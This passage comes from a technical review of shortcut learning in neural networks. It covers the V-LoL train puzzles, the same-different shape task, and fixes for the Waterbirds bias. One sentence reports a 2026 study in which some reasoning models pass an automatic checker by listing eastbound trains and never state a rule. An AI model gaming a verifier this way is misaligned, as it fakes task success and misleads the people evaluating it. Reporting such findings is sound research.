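| Vision transformer | 79.42 | 49.47 | 98.91 | 51.09 |
| αILP | 100 | 100 | 99.75 | 100 |
| Aleph with detector | 99.83 | 98.01 | 99.82 | 100 |
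| Popper with detector | 90.50 | 10.98 | 99.64 | 54.88 |
| Aleph with true features | 99.99 | 98.21 | 100 | 100 |
| Popper with true features | 95.72 | 3.56 | 100 | 36.14 |

All the trains in a given column have the same correct answer, so 50% has no special meaning here. It is more useful to ask how a classifier that ignored the order of the loads would have done. Suppose it correctly called a share $p$ of the trains westbound before the swap. It would give the same answers afterwards, when every train is eastbound, and so its accuracy would be

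$$1 - p.$$

The ResNet would have scored 14.6% if the swap had not affected its answers. It scored 30.0%, so the swap did affect them, but only for a minority of the trains. The share of trains called eastbound rose more for EfficientNet, from 15.9% to 45.9%, and for the vision transformer, from 20.6% to 49.5%. These two networks were more sensitive to the order but still far from reliable. EfficientNet's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 24 points after the swap.

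Some of the networks' errors may also be due to swaps that produced combinations absent from training. In the default trains, for example, long cars can carry barrels but never golden vases. However, αILP and Aleph classified the same trains almost perfectly.

The roofs in the second test are redundant but relevant to the rule, although Helff and colleagues call them "redundant and class-irrelevant artefacts". A golden vase always travels in a short car, so a vase car with a roof is a short, closed car, which is enough to make the train eastbound. Each of these trains was therefore eastbound for two reasons, and removing the roofs left only one. A network that changed its answer when the roofs were removed may have been using the first half of Theory X, or something close to it, without having learned the second, rather than being distracted by a meaningless detail.

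Both tests end with trains that are eastbound only because of the order of their loads. The ResNet recognised 30.0% of these trains as eastbound in one test and 29.4% in the other, so it had probably learned very little about that half of the rule.

These tests used different networks from the ones that scored above 97%. Helff and colleagues used 1,000 training pictures unless they stated otherwise, and they give no other number for these tests, so the ResNet that fell to 30% had about 87% accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The ResNet trained on 8,000 pictures misclassified only about seven in every 2,000 trains. Unless trains whose label depends on the order of their loads are very rare, it must have learned some way to recognise them. It might have passed the swap test, but the researchers do not report trying it.

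### The rule Popper probably found

Popper, a purely symbolic system, had the lowest score in the table when it was given the true features, which amounts to perfect perception. Its score fell from 95.72% to 3.56% after the swap. By the same calculation as before, a classifier that ignored the order would have fallen to 4.28%, so Popper's rules almost certainly didn't use the order.

A classifier that used only "the train has a short, closed car" would go from 100% to 0% on the swap test, close to Popper's result. It would also classify every train correctly before the roofs were removed, as Popper did. Popper therefore probably learned only the first half of Theory X, which would make its rule a shortcut.

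The roof test suggests that Popper had learned something else as well. Without roofs, no train has a closed car, so a classifier with only the first half of the rule would score 0%. Popper scored 36%. It may have recognised some short, closed cars by their colour. Removing a roof doesn't change a car's colour, so a rule such as "the train has a red car" would still give the right answer for some of the trains. The trains in the swap test started out westbound, so they had no short, closed cars and none of the colours that go with such cars, and a colour rule wouldn't help to classify them. This explanation fits both results, but it is a guess, because Helff and colleagues don't print Popper's rules.

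Why Popper missed the second half is also unclear. The researchers allowed it up to ten rules, each with up to six conditions, and the missing half takes only five as they write it (two cars, their two loads and the order). The search may have been too large. Popper in its original form searches for a complete set of rules, and a set with both halves of Theory X is much longer than one with only the first. If the search stopped early, the shorter set could have been the best one found by then.

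Aleph's way of searching suits this problem better. Once it has a rule for short, closed cars, it sets aside the trains that rule covers, and the eastbound trains that remain are the ones with a vase in front of a barrel. After the swap, Aleph scored 98.21% and Popper scored 3.56%. Both had the same true features and expressed their rules in logic, so the difference must come from how they searched and how the researchers configured them.

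Later versions of Popper cope better with imperfect data. *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (2024) compares several versions on finding a pattern of related objects in satellite images. On the hardest images, the basic version's score dropped to zero. Versions designed to tolerate noise did somewhat better, and Propper, an extension that uses the probabilities of the detected objects, did best. Popper's crashes and poor scores in V-LoL therefore show what one version could do in 2023. But uncertainty about objects does not explain the failure on the swap test with the true features, where nothing was uncertain, so handling it better would not fix that failure.

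### Trains that break the usual combinations

The strongest evidence against the well-trained networks comes from testing them on trains with randomly chosen features. Helff and colleagues trained the three networks on the default trains, then tested them on random ones, in which long cars could carry vases and any colour could go with any roof. The labels still followed Theory X. Accuracy fell close to chance for all three networks, whether they had trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 pictures. The gap in accuracy between default and random test trains was largest with 10,000, because more data raised accuracy on the default trains without a comparable improvement on the random ones.

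The result is worse than it may seem, because half of Theory X would have been enough for a good score. If the generator picks lengths and roofs evenly, a car is short half the time and closed four times out of five, so it is both 40% of the time. The chance that a train of three cars has at least one such car is

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^3 \approx 78\%.$$

Trains that are eastbound only because of their loads are rare by comparison, since they need two particular loads in the right order and no short, closed car. A classifier that had learned only that a short, closed car means eastbound would therefore get nearly all the random trains right. The networks were near chance, so they had probably not learned even this part of the rule in a form that carried over to the random trains.

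The networks may instead have learned features that accompany short, closed cars in the default trains, such as a peaked roof or one of the two telltale colours. These features are misleading in the random trains, where a peaked roof can sit on a long car and about 78% of three-car trains, eastbound or westbound, have at least one car in one of the two colours. A network that relied on colour would call most trains eastbound and score about 50%. Helff and colleagues conclude more generally that the networks had learned strong correlations between the features, but they did not test which ones mattered.

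More pictures of default trains could not fix this, because none of them would show a grey car that is long or open. The generator could have produced a training set with random combinations, which would be the obvious remedy, but Helff and colleagues don't report training the three classifiers on one. The perception network for the logical systems did learn from 10,000 random trains. Its training images included vases in long cars and every combination of colour and roof, which probably helped it to recognise each feature separately. The paper gives no results for the logical systems on the random test set, so we don't know how much their accuracy would have dropped.

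Unfamiliar scenes caused a different pattern of errors. The researchers trained the networks on trains in front of a plain background and tested them on trains in a desert, in a desert with sky, and in a scene with fisheye distortion. They write that accuracy dropped to about the level of guessing, but their figures show this only for EfficientNet. With 8,000 training images, EfficientNet averaged 58% over the three new scenes, while the ResNet and the vision transformer both averaged 81%. More data had helped those two, which averaged 67% and 61% respectively with 100 images. EfficientNet had the highest accuracy of the three on familiar scenes, at 99.86%, and the lowest on new ones, so accuracy on familiar scenes was a poor guide to accuracy on new ones.

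After training on trains with at most four cars, nearly all the systems, including the logical ones, lost a good deal of accuracy on trains with seven. A rule such as Theory X applies to a train of any length, so the logical systems must have either misread cars or learned rules that only worked for short trains.

### The trains as a written puzzle

*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct successor to V-LoL, but it uses text instead of pictures. Language models receive a written list of facts about each train and must produce a rule. Its benchmark, SLR-Bench, has 20 levels of difficulty grouped into four tiers. GPT-5, released in 2025, solved 100% of the basic tasks, 90% of the easy ones, 72% of the medium ones and 46% of the hard ones. In the V-LoL experiments, Llama 2 and the ChatGPT models of 2023 received written descriptions of 8 or 20 trains, and the rules they produced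 did no better than guessing.

On SLR-Bench, training a small Llama model also raised the score more than switching to a larger one did. On a scale from 0 to 20, the model with 8 billion parameters scored 3.8 and the one with 70 billion scored 5.6. After training on the benchmark's training set, the smaller model scored 8.7. The test tasks used different rules from the training tasks, so it had not simply memorised the answers. The tasks don't involve perception, and even the smaller model is several hundred times the size of a ResNet18, so the result doesn't carry over directly to small image classifiers.

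A correct score on these tasks can also be misleading. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that some reasoning models pass the automatic check by listing which trains are eastbound instead of stating a general rule.

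## The same-different relation: a small network that fails under one training method and succeeds under another

Helff and colleagues trained their networks on the trains only in the ordinary way, so we can't tell whether the architecture or the training method caused the failures. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with meta-learning on a simpler task, deciding whether two shapes in a picture are the same, whatever the shapes are. They used the same small convolutional networks and the same pictures for both methods. The networks mostly did no better than chance after ordinary training, but after meta-learning, one with six convolutional layers got nearly every picture right.

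According to Matthew Ricci, a machine learning researcher at Brown University, whether two objects are the same is the simplest question about an image "that has nothing to do with its features" (Quanta Magazine, 2021). A picture of two blue triangles and a picture of two red circles both show objects that are the same, although the pictures share neither shape nor color.

### A shortcut without a planted confounder

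The same-different task is hard even without a planted confounder. In CLEVR-Hans, one feature (grey) predicts the class. In the same-different task, any given shape can appear in a "same" picture or a "different" one, so a network can't get the answer by recognising individual shapes. But it can still fit the training pictures by using shortcuts instead of learning the relation. It might memorise particular pairs, or learn a comparison that only works for thin outlines or for shapes a certain distance apart.

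To test for these shortcuts, experimenters keep the rule but change the kind of shape, for example from thin curves to solid polygons, because there is no link between a feature and a class to break. New shapes of the same kind are a weaker test because they detect a network that has memorised pairs, but not one whose comparison depends on the outlines being thin.

### Small networks and twenty million pictures

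Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, used the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 yes-or-no problems about simple closed curves. They trained nine convolutional networks, with two, four or six convolutional layers, on a million pictures per problem. The networks learned many of the problems about position, such as whether one shape lies inside another, but did worse on every problem about sameness. On the hardest one, where one shape is the mirror image of the other, the best network was barely above chance, while people need about six examples to learn the rule.

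The 23 problems use different pictures, so the pictures rather than the rules might explain the difference. Kim and colleagues therefore made a second test that uses the same pictures for two rules. Each picture shows small square patterns of black and white pixels on a blank background, and a network learns either whether two of the patterns match or whether they lie side by side or one above the other. With up to 20 million training pictures, a four-layer network learned the position rule at once in every run. It learned the sameness rule less well, and when the picture was more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the runs never did better than guessing.

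The way the difficulty grew is informative. Enlarging the patterns from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to over 500 trillion, yet it made no visible difference to learning, so the network can't have been memorising patterns. Kim and colleagues suggest that it learned "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one region of the picture from another. For two patterns whose positions differ by $d$, such a filter computes

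$$r_d = \sum_i w_i\,(x_{p+i} - x_{p+d+i}),$$

where $x$ gives the pixel values, $p$ is the position of the first pattern, and $i$ runs over its pixels. If the patterns match, the result is zero. The catch is that every offset $d$ needs its own filters. Two 4×4 patterns can have about 1,400 different offsets in a picture 30 pixels wide, counting opposite directions once, and about 62,000 in one 180 pixels wide.

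A bigger network didn't solve the problem. Versions with twice as many convolutional layers or more than twice as many weights were more accurate in the runs where they learned, but more of their runs failed completely.

Two other designs gave opposite results. A relation network, which compares every pair of locations in the convolutional features, learned to match coloured squares and circles with about 90% accuracy, but did no better than chance on pictures with a colour-shape combination missing from training. A Siamese network, which receives each pattern as a separate picture and runs both through copies of the same layers, learned the sameness rule within five million pictures at every size. However, the researchers had already separated the patterns for it. They concluded that abstract visual reasoning needs mechanisms for picking out individual objects, presumably through feedback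 connections that these networks lack.

### Deeper networks and unfamiliar shapes

That conclusion was too strong, at least for new shapes of the same kind. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) objects that the conclusion rests on rather small networks, and a 50-layer ResNet did learn the task. A review, *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* (Stabinger, Peer and Rodríguez-Sánchez, 2021), describes pretrained ResNets that passed 95% on four sameness problems, including the one with mirror images, after 400,000 training pictures. It also describes a method that solved many of the sameness problems from only 20 pictures, without using symbols or picking out objects. The method first computes a picture's spatial frequencies, among which a repeated shape leaves regular peaks.

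Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, then ran the harder test, using nine new families of shapes, among them irregular polygons, solid polygons, coloured outlines, arrows, and bent lines made of two open squares. They took ResNets pretrained on photographs or sketches and trained them on 28,000 pictures of the original curves. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random "same" picture a higher "same" score than a random "different" one, so 0.5 is chance.

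The ResNets scored above 0.9 on new curves and above 0.8 on the three families most like them. On coloured outlines, solid polygons, bent lines and arrows, the 50-layer version scored 0.7 or less. Networks with 18 to 152 layers showed the same pattern. Training on all families but one improved scores on most of the left-out families, but scores on bent lines stayed low. Networks trained on all ten families did poorly on three of four new ones, mostly by calling different shapes the same. One of these three differed from the bent lines only by an extra horizontal stroke.

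Even a Siamese version, with the two shapes already separated, did not generalise to every family. Puebla and Bowers concluded that "some sort of symbolic machinery may be necessary". De Olim Gaul and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about CLEVR-Hans three years later. In the Quanta article, Puebla thought it very unlikely that convolutional networks would solve the problem without some addition. Christina Funke, who had worked on the earlier reply, agreed that the networks tested were not generalising but warned against concluding that convolutional networks in general can't learn the concept.

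### Help from pretraining

The first clear success on unfamiliar shapes came from a larger model. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) compared a 50-layer ResNet (23 million weights) with a vision transformer (86 million). Some copies started from random weights, some from ImageNet training, and some from CLIP, which trains a network to match 400 million images with their captions. Each copy then learned from 6,400 pictures of one kind: black squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of objects.

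When trained from random weights, neither network beat chance on new squiggles. After training on squiggles alone, the CLIP transformer scored 97.7% on characters, 99.1% on coloured shapes and 96.7% on photographs. (These are medians of five runs, one of which did much worse.) The CLIP ResNet scored between 82% and 87% on the same three image types. CLIP transformers also reached 80% to 90% on realistic 3D scenes, where no two objects match pixel by pixel because of lighting and rotation.

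The choice of training pictures mattered as much as the pretraining. The same CLIP transformer, trained on photographs, scored exactly 50% on squiggles. The coloured shapes show why this can happen. Their "same" objects match in colour, texture and shape, and their "different" ones differ in all three, so colour is an unintended confounder, and comparing it alone always gives the right answer. A transformer trained from random weights relied heavily on colour. It called 86% of pairs "same" when only their colours matched, but only 15% when only their shapes did. CLIP pretraining cut the first figure to 12%, though the network still called 89% of pairs "same" when they matched in colour and texture but not in shape. Squiggles have no colour or texture to compare, so a network trained on them has to use shape.

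Puebla and Bowers were not persuaded by Tartaglini and colleagues' results, whose tests had omitted four of Puebla and Bowers's hardest families. In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024), they trained the CLIP transformer on the original curves and tested it on 13 families. It averaged 72.7%, against 68.9% for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Part of the disagreement may come from line thickness, since Tartaglini and colleagues had thickened their squiggles to three pixels to make them easier to see. Still, CLIP's pretraining on hundreds of millions of images did not produce a same-different comparison that worked for every shape.

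### The same pictures, two training methods

Gupta and colleagues used the small networks from 2018, with two, four or six convolutional layers and no pretraining. They trained them on ten tasks, one with the original curves and nine with the shape families from 2022. Each task applies the same rule, judging sameness, to a different kind of shape.

Ordinary training looks for a single set of weights $\phi$ with the lowest total error over the tasks $t$:

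$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conventional}} = \sum_t L_t(\phi).$$

The other method was MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which looks for a good set of starting weights $\theta$. It divides the pictures into small "episodes", each with shapes of one kind. An episode has a support set of 4 to 10 labelled pictures for practice and a query set of 3 more. A copy of the network takes a practice step on the support set, and the method then measures how well that copy does on the query set. With $S$ and $Q$ marking the two sets, it minimises

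$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAML}} = \sum_t L_t^{Q}(\phi_t), \qquad \phi_t = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_t^{S}(\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the practice step. After each round, the method discards the copy and adjusts $\theta$ so that the same practice would have worked better. Over thousands of episodes, this selects starting weights from which a few examples of an unfamiliar kind of shape are enough.

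A standard approximation helps to explain why this might discourage memorising. If the practice step is small, then

$$L^{Q}(\phi_t) \approx L^{Q}(\theta) - \alpha\, \nabla L^{Q}(\theta) \cdot \nabla L^{S}(\theta).$$

The first term is the usual error. The second favours weights where a change that helps with the support pictures also helps with the query pictures. A better way of comparing shapes helps with both, but memorising the two squiggles in a support picture does not help with the query pictures, which contain other squiggles. Gupta and colleagues give much the same explanation in words, but did not look inside the networks to check it.

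Both methods used the same data, 1,000 episodes for each of the ten kinds of shape, or roughly 100,000 pictures. For ordinary training, the researchers joined all the episodes into one long list. Networks trained this way averaged almost exactly 50% at all three depths when tested on new pictures of the same kinds of shape. The six-layer network trained with MAML was almost perfect on all ten kinds, but the two-layer network remained at chance on most of them even with MAML.

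The two-layer network was an exception among the ordinary networks, scoring 99% on the "scrambled" family and 80% on the bent lines. Gupta and colleagues suggest that shallow networks pick up the straight, right-angled lines in these pictures. On the scrambled family, the network may simply have learned to spot a broken polygon. According to the published description, a "same" picture shows two intact polygons, while a "different" one shows an intact polygon and one that has been cut up and rearranged, so a network can get every answer right without comparing the two.

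The most important test used a kind of shape left out of training. The six-layer network scored about 95% or more on each omitted kind except arrows, bent lines and scrambled polygons. Its score was lowest on bent lines, though still consistently above chance. The pretrained ResNets of 2022 had also done worst on these three kinds, and Gupta and colleagues report that their much smaller network scored higher than the ResNets on all three.

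### How far the success reaches

With one training method, a six-layer convolutional network learned to judge sameness for most of these shapes, even though it had never trained on them and had no symbols, object-finding module or pretraining. The architecture was therefore not the obstacle for those shapes. This weakens the argument that the networks' failures show a need for symbolic reasoning, both here and in the CLEVR-Hans experiment, where the researchers trained each neural baseline in only one way.

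The result has several limits. The network is trained on a few labelled pictures of the new kind before it is tested, whereas the ResNets of 2022 were not. Ten pictures are too few to teach a small network the relation from scratch, so the starting weights probably contain most of it. But Gupta and colleagues don't report how accurate the network is without this extra training, or how accurate an ordinarily trained network is with it. The two training runs also used different learning rates, 0.001 for ordinary training and 0.0001 for adjusting the starting weights, so they didn't differ quite only in method.

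Many of the shapes that the researchers left out also closely resembled shapes in the training set. Irregular, regular, open, thick-lined, coloured and solid polygons all come from nearly the same drawing procedure, so a network that has never seen a solid polygon has still seen the others. Arrows and bent lines have no similar counterparts, and they are two of the three families on which accuracy dropped. The 95% is good evidence that the network generalises to a new style of polygon, but weaker evidence that it has learned a concept that covers any shape.

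Lastly, someone had to collect several kinds of shape and specify which pictures belonged together. The confounded pictures in CLEVR-Hans lack this variety. MAML uses both practice pictures and query pictures, and if the large cube is grey in both, a training update that makes the network rely on grey improves its answers on both. MAML would then favour the intended rule no more than ordinary training does.

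Other recent work on simpler inputs also suggests that training conditions matter. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies plain multilayer networks and gives a central role to how much their internal representations change during training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses networks that learned a harder version of the task, judging whether two pairs show the same relation. They learned it with standard training when each object was a pattern spread over many numbers. The paper argues that one such network compares the first pair, compares the second, and then checks whether the two results agree. This procedure can be written as one line of logic, but nobody built it into the network.

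### Building the comparison into the network

Another way to get the intended rule is to change the architecture so that the shortcut becomes hard to express. Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, did this with a network called OCRA. Slot attention first separates the objects and gives each one a list of numbers for its appearance, $z$, and another for its position. For every pair of objects $a$ and $b$, the network then computes

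$$s_{ab} = (W z_a)^{\top} (W z_b), \qquad r_{ab} = s_{ab}\, v,$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $v$ hold learned weights. The first step reduces the two appearances to one number, $s_{ab}$, which measures how similar they are, and the second turns that number back into a list that the next stage can read. The last stage, a transformer, receives these similarities and the objects' positions, but never the appearances themselves. It can't memorise what a particular shape looks like, because that information doesn't reach it. Researchers call this design a relational bottleneck. It adds structure but no logical rules, and a transformer still makes the decision.

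Webb and colleagues trained OCRA on problems made from only five characters and tested it on 95 others. In one task, the network is given a pair of characters and has to choose which of two other pairs shows the same relation. OCRA scored 85.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the similarity computation with an ordinary small network that had access to the characters' appearances lowered accuracy to 63.6%. Accuracy was 56.6% without the slots and 58.7% without pretraining for the slot module, so OCRA needed both of these as well as the similarity computation. In pretraining, the slot module had learned to separate objects by using 180,000 unlabeled pictures of other characters.

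The 2024 study by Puebla and Bowers included OCRA and several other networks that pick out objects. The table shows their average accuracy, in per cent, on the 13 unfamiliar shape families. In the first task, the network chooses which of two shapes matches a third. The last task is the one with pairs from OCRA's own test.

| Network | Matching a shape | Same or different | Matching a relation |
|---|---|---|---|
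| GAMR (shifts attention and stores what it finds) | 81.2 | 79.8 | 69.2 |
| OCRA | 83.4 | 73.9 | 62.5 |
| CLIP transformer | 72.2 | 72.7 | 70.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 62.6 |
| Slot attention with a relation network | 81.7 | 67.2 | 50.0 |

The networks that separate objects are clearly better than the ResNet at matching one shape to another, but they lose most of that advantage when they have to compare relations. On that task, OCRA does about as well as the ResNet, and slot attention with a relation network did not learn it even on the training shapes. OCRA's bottleneck removes appearance from the decision step, but its similarity scores still depend on features learned from particular pictures. If those features describe arrows badly, the scores will be unreliable.

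An earlier bottleneck design, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, did worse. Its designers had reported that it applied learned rules to unseen icons. Puebla and Bowers could not get it to learn the original curves at all, and they found that its perfect generalisation on the designers' own test came from a shortcut.

Later papers raise other objections to OCRA. *Slot Abstractors* (2024) points out that it doesn't scale to many objects and handles only one kind of relation, and proposes a successor. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) criticizes such networks for leaving the learned rules implicit in their weights. That is a good reason to want symbols if people need to read the rule, but it doesn't show that a network needs symbols to be accurate.

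Puebla and Bowers also trained some of the networks on a richer set with many of the shape families, then tested them on rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. GAMR did best overall but still lost a good deal of accuracy on the new shapes. Gupta and colleagues did not include these four families. Testing their six-layer network on them would be harder than leaving out one polygon among many.

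## Birds on the wrong background: repairing a ResNet without symbols or a larger model

CLEVR-Hans, the trains and the same-different shapes all come from drawing programs. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, an image set made by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. Water backgrounds show an ocean or a lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. The classifier has to decide whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird.

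In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. Background is therefore a confounder, but an imperfect one, because some training pictures break the link. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the sizes of the four groups. (They attach some of the numbers to the wrong groups. The table follows the original description, in which waterbirds on land are the rarest.)

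| Training pictures | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures right, or 95%. But it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

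The 50-layer ResNet that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3% on the test pictures but got only 60.0% right in its worst group, waterbirds on land. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so missing 40% of them lowers the average by only about half a point.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all pictures, so a group of 56 has very little influence. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the error of the worst group:

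$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $g$ for one of the four groups, $n_g$ for its size, and $\ell$ for the classification error on one picture. This method is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). In practice, the program gives each group an importance $q_g$, which rises when the error on that group is high, and multiplies each weight adjustment by the importance of the picture's group. The network never receives the group label as an input, so it can classify new pictures without one.

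On its own, this change raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds but didn't raise it on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the confounder. The gains were limited because a large network can fit every training picture, including the 56 waterbirds on land, partly by memorising them. The worst group's training error is then already close to zero, which leaves almost nothing to minimise.

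Sagawa and colleagues fixed this by stopping the network from fitting the training set perfectly. They raised the penalty on large weights from 0.0001 to 1.0, and group DRO then reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. With the same penalty, ordinary training dropped to 21.3%. When the network can't fit every picture, ordinary training leaves the errors in the rare group because they raise the average loss least.

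Memorisation also hurts accuracy more on small groups, so the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's error, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found a much cheaper repair, which leaves almost the entire network as it was. The last layer of a ResNet computes the score for a class as a weighted sum,

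$$s(x) = \sum_k w_k\, h_k(x) + b,$$

where the features $h_k(x)$ are the numbers that the earlier layers produce for picture $x$. The repair changes only the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the confounded pictures.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Take pictures that the network has not trained on, and keep equal numbers from all four groups.
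4. Fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

The researchers repeated the last two steps ten times with different random selections and averaged the weights. They took the balanced pictures from the Waterbirds validation set of about 1,200. By a rough count, its smallest groups have about 140 pictures each, so each refit used about 560. They call the method deep feature reweighting, or DFR.

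The table shows average and worst-group accuracy (%) for both repairs. All the networks are 50-layer ResNets pretrained on ImageNet. "Equal sampling" means ordinary training with the same share of pictures from each group.

| Source | Training | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA average | CelebA worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | ordinary | 97.0 | 63.7 | 94.9 | 47.8 |
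| Sagawa and colleagues | equal sampling | 95.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 83.3 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | ordinary | 98.1 | 74.9 | 95.3 | 46.9 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | last layer refitted | 94.2 | 92.9 | 91.3 | 88.3 |

The two ordinary networks differ by 11 points on the worst group of Waterbirds, so the small differences between the repaired ones don't mean much. Equal sampling gives most of the benefit of group DRO. Both repairs lower the average on Waterbirds by about four points. This makes sense because the background helps with 95% of the pictures that the average represents.

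### The bird was already in the features

The refit worked, so the frozen layers must have encoded more than the background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey and leaving the networks unchanged. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training birds on the matching background | Test pictures with scenery | Test pictures on plain grey |
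|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94 |

The network in the bottom row never saw a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so the bird and the background predicted the label equally well in its training pictures. It still learned to tell the birds apart almost as well as a network trained only on birds against a grey background, which scored 95.5%.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a picture's score is close to the sum of one score for the bird and one for the background. In a picture of a gull in a forest, the gull raises the score for "waterbird" and the trees lower it, and the trees can have the larger effect. Refitting the last layer reduces their influence. *HSFM* (2026), a later repair method, is based on the same diagnosis, that the fault often lies in the decision rule applied to the features rather than in the features themselves.

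ImageNet includes many kinds of bird, so these networks may have learned their bird features during pretraining. To test whether pretraining was essential, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet from random weights on pictures with two halves. The top half, the confounder, showed a 0 or a 1. The bottom half, which defined the class, showed a 7 or a 9 in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in a third.

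When the top half matched the class in every training picture, the network got 0% of the worst group right. Logistic regression on its features, fitted to balanced pictures, could still recover the bottom half with high accuracy for digits and clothes, but not for cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. When the top half matched in only 99% of the training pictures, the features contained good information about cars and trucks too. So a network without pretraining can encode the intended feature even under complete confounding, but not if that feature is too much harder than the shortcut.

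In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical images. They concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

### What the group labels contribute

Both repairs work without symbols, concept supervision or a larger network, but they require information that ordinary training doesn't use. Group DRO needs a background label for every training picture, while refitting the last layer needs labels for only a few hundred held-out pictures. Either way, a person has to know that background is the confounder. In a balanced set, the background no longer predicts the bird, so the pictures themselves provide this information to the model.

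Imperfect group labels can still help. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, making 64 groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with ordinary training under the same weight penalty.

Methods described as needing no group labels often use some for tuning. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) separates methods that use group labels in training, methods that use them only on the validation set, and methods that use none. Just Train Twice, for example, trains one network, finds the pictures it gets wrong, and gives them extra weight when training a second. It reaches 86.7% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, but its designers chose its settings using group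 labels on the validation set.

Without group labels, the shortfall is larger. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares ordinary training with two methods that don't use them. CVaR DRO concentrates on the pictures with the highest error, whatever their group. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks: the first relies on easy features, and the second gives extra weight to pictures that are hard for the first. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

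| Method | 95% of birds on the matching background | 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9 | 46.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 73.1 | 58.0 |
| Learning from Failure | 79.1 | 61.5 |

On the usual version, Learning from Failure closes about half of the gap between ordinary training and the repairs that use group labels. Its gain on the fully confounded version bears more on whether symbols are needed. Every training picture in that version shows a bird on its matching background, so either one predicts the label, yet Learning from Failure made the network rely more on the bird. But at 61.5% accuracy, the network made far too many mistakes to count as having learned the intended rule.

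Some newer methods come much closer to the repairs with group labels. In a list of published Waterbirds results for 50-layer ResNets, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, give 91.8% for the refit with balanced groups and 90.4% for automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which refits the last layer without group labels. AFR gives each held-out picture a weight proportional to

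$$e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i},$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct class, and then adjusts for the sizes of the classes. If $\gamma$ is 4, a picture with a probability of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with 0.9. The pictures that the network gets wrong are mostly birds on the wrong background, so this weighting makes the groups more equal.

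Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, argue that such hidden balancing explains most of the success of refits without group labels. They varied the ratio of rare to common groups in the training and held-out sets, keeping the number of pictures constant. Refitting the last layer clearly helped only if the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. In an earlier study, refitting with only the classes balanced had seemed to improve Waterbirds accuracy, but that refit used part of the Waterbirds validation set, in which half the birds of each type are on the wrong background. Hill and colleagues conclude that refitting on fully balanced groups is probably the upper limit for these methods.

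### Eight pictures per rare group

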